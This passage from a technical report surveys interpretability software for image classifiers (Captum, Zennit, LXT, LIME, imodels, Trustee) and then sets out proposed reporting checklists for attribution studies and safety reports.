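Captum is the broadest of the maintained packages for PyTorch, a deep-learning library. It covers gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. Version 0.9.0 requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later, and Anaconda's *captum* page records an update in April 2026. The developers have retired Captum Insights, the package's visual interface. For Integrated Gradients, Captum can return the error in the completeness check. A pixel that matches the baseline may have contributed even if its attribution is zero, although Captum's documentation states that an attribution of zero means no contribution.

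Zennit is the main package for LRP, and its latest version on 1 December 2026 was 1.0.0, from 2025. It has ready-made combinations of rules, including the one suggested for the pedestrian classifier, and can temporarily merge certain layers that the rules would otherwise handle badly. The model and its activation functions must be built from standard PyTorch modules, so a maker may have to rewrite parts of the network first. Anders and colleagues, who developed Zennit, report that Captum offers only the epsilon rule and cannot assign different rules to different layers. They describe iNNvestigate as the closest equivalent for TensorFlow and Keras, and list TorchRay and DeepExplain as unmaintained. Their companion package CoRelAy runs SpRAy, and ViRelAy displays the resulting groups of heatmaps.

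LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*) provides AttnLRP for vision transformers and several language models. According to its licence note, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, so a car maker should take legal advice before using any LRP software commercially.

LIME's official package has seen little recent work. Its last release, version 0.2.0.1, dates from June 2020, according to the package index piwheels. In 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded 124 open issues and no change to the code since July 2024. The method is simple enough for users to write their own version, which the hospital would have to do to submit every combination of regions.

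No standard package builds global trees to explain image classifiers. The imodels package, a collection of interpretable models for tabular data, includes a tool that trains a black-box model and then distils it into a readable one. Ecosyste.ms lists a new release of imodels in October 2026. Trustee, designed for machine learning in computer networks, extracts a decision tree from an existing model. With both packages, the user must do the hardest part, turning each image into named features.

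### Reporting checklists

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, and stress that it is not an agreed standard. A report should state:

1. the model, its training and the output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the display changes the values
3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be missing
5. the path, or the way of sampling altered inputs
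6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the number of steps or samples, the seeds and the uncertainty
8. the result of a randomisation test
9. a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability
10. the known failures that could apply.

Their short sample entry for Integrated Gradients records that the method was used to explain the class score of a ResNet-50, with a blurred baseline and 200 steps, and that the numerical error was under 1% compared with 2,000 steps. Jia, Zhao and Li have a shorter list of requirements. They want anyone who deploys a heatmap to publish a faithfulness score, the result of a black-box method for comparison, and the fill used in the test.

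Both proposals would let another team repeat the analysis, but neither includes which decision depended on the explanation or which result would have changed that decision. A safety report should include this information, along with the outcome of the planted-fault test and the date on which the team fixed its settings. The ten items also do not cover global trees. For a tree, the report should state where the features came from, which images the software used, the limit on the tree's size, how much the tree changes between runs, and its fidelity for each dangerous class.
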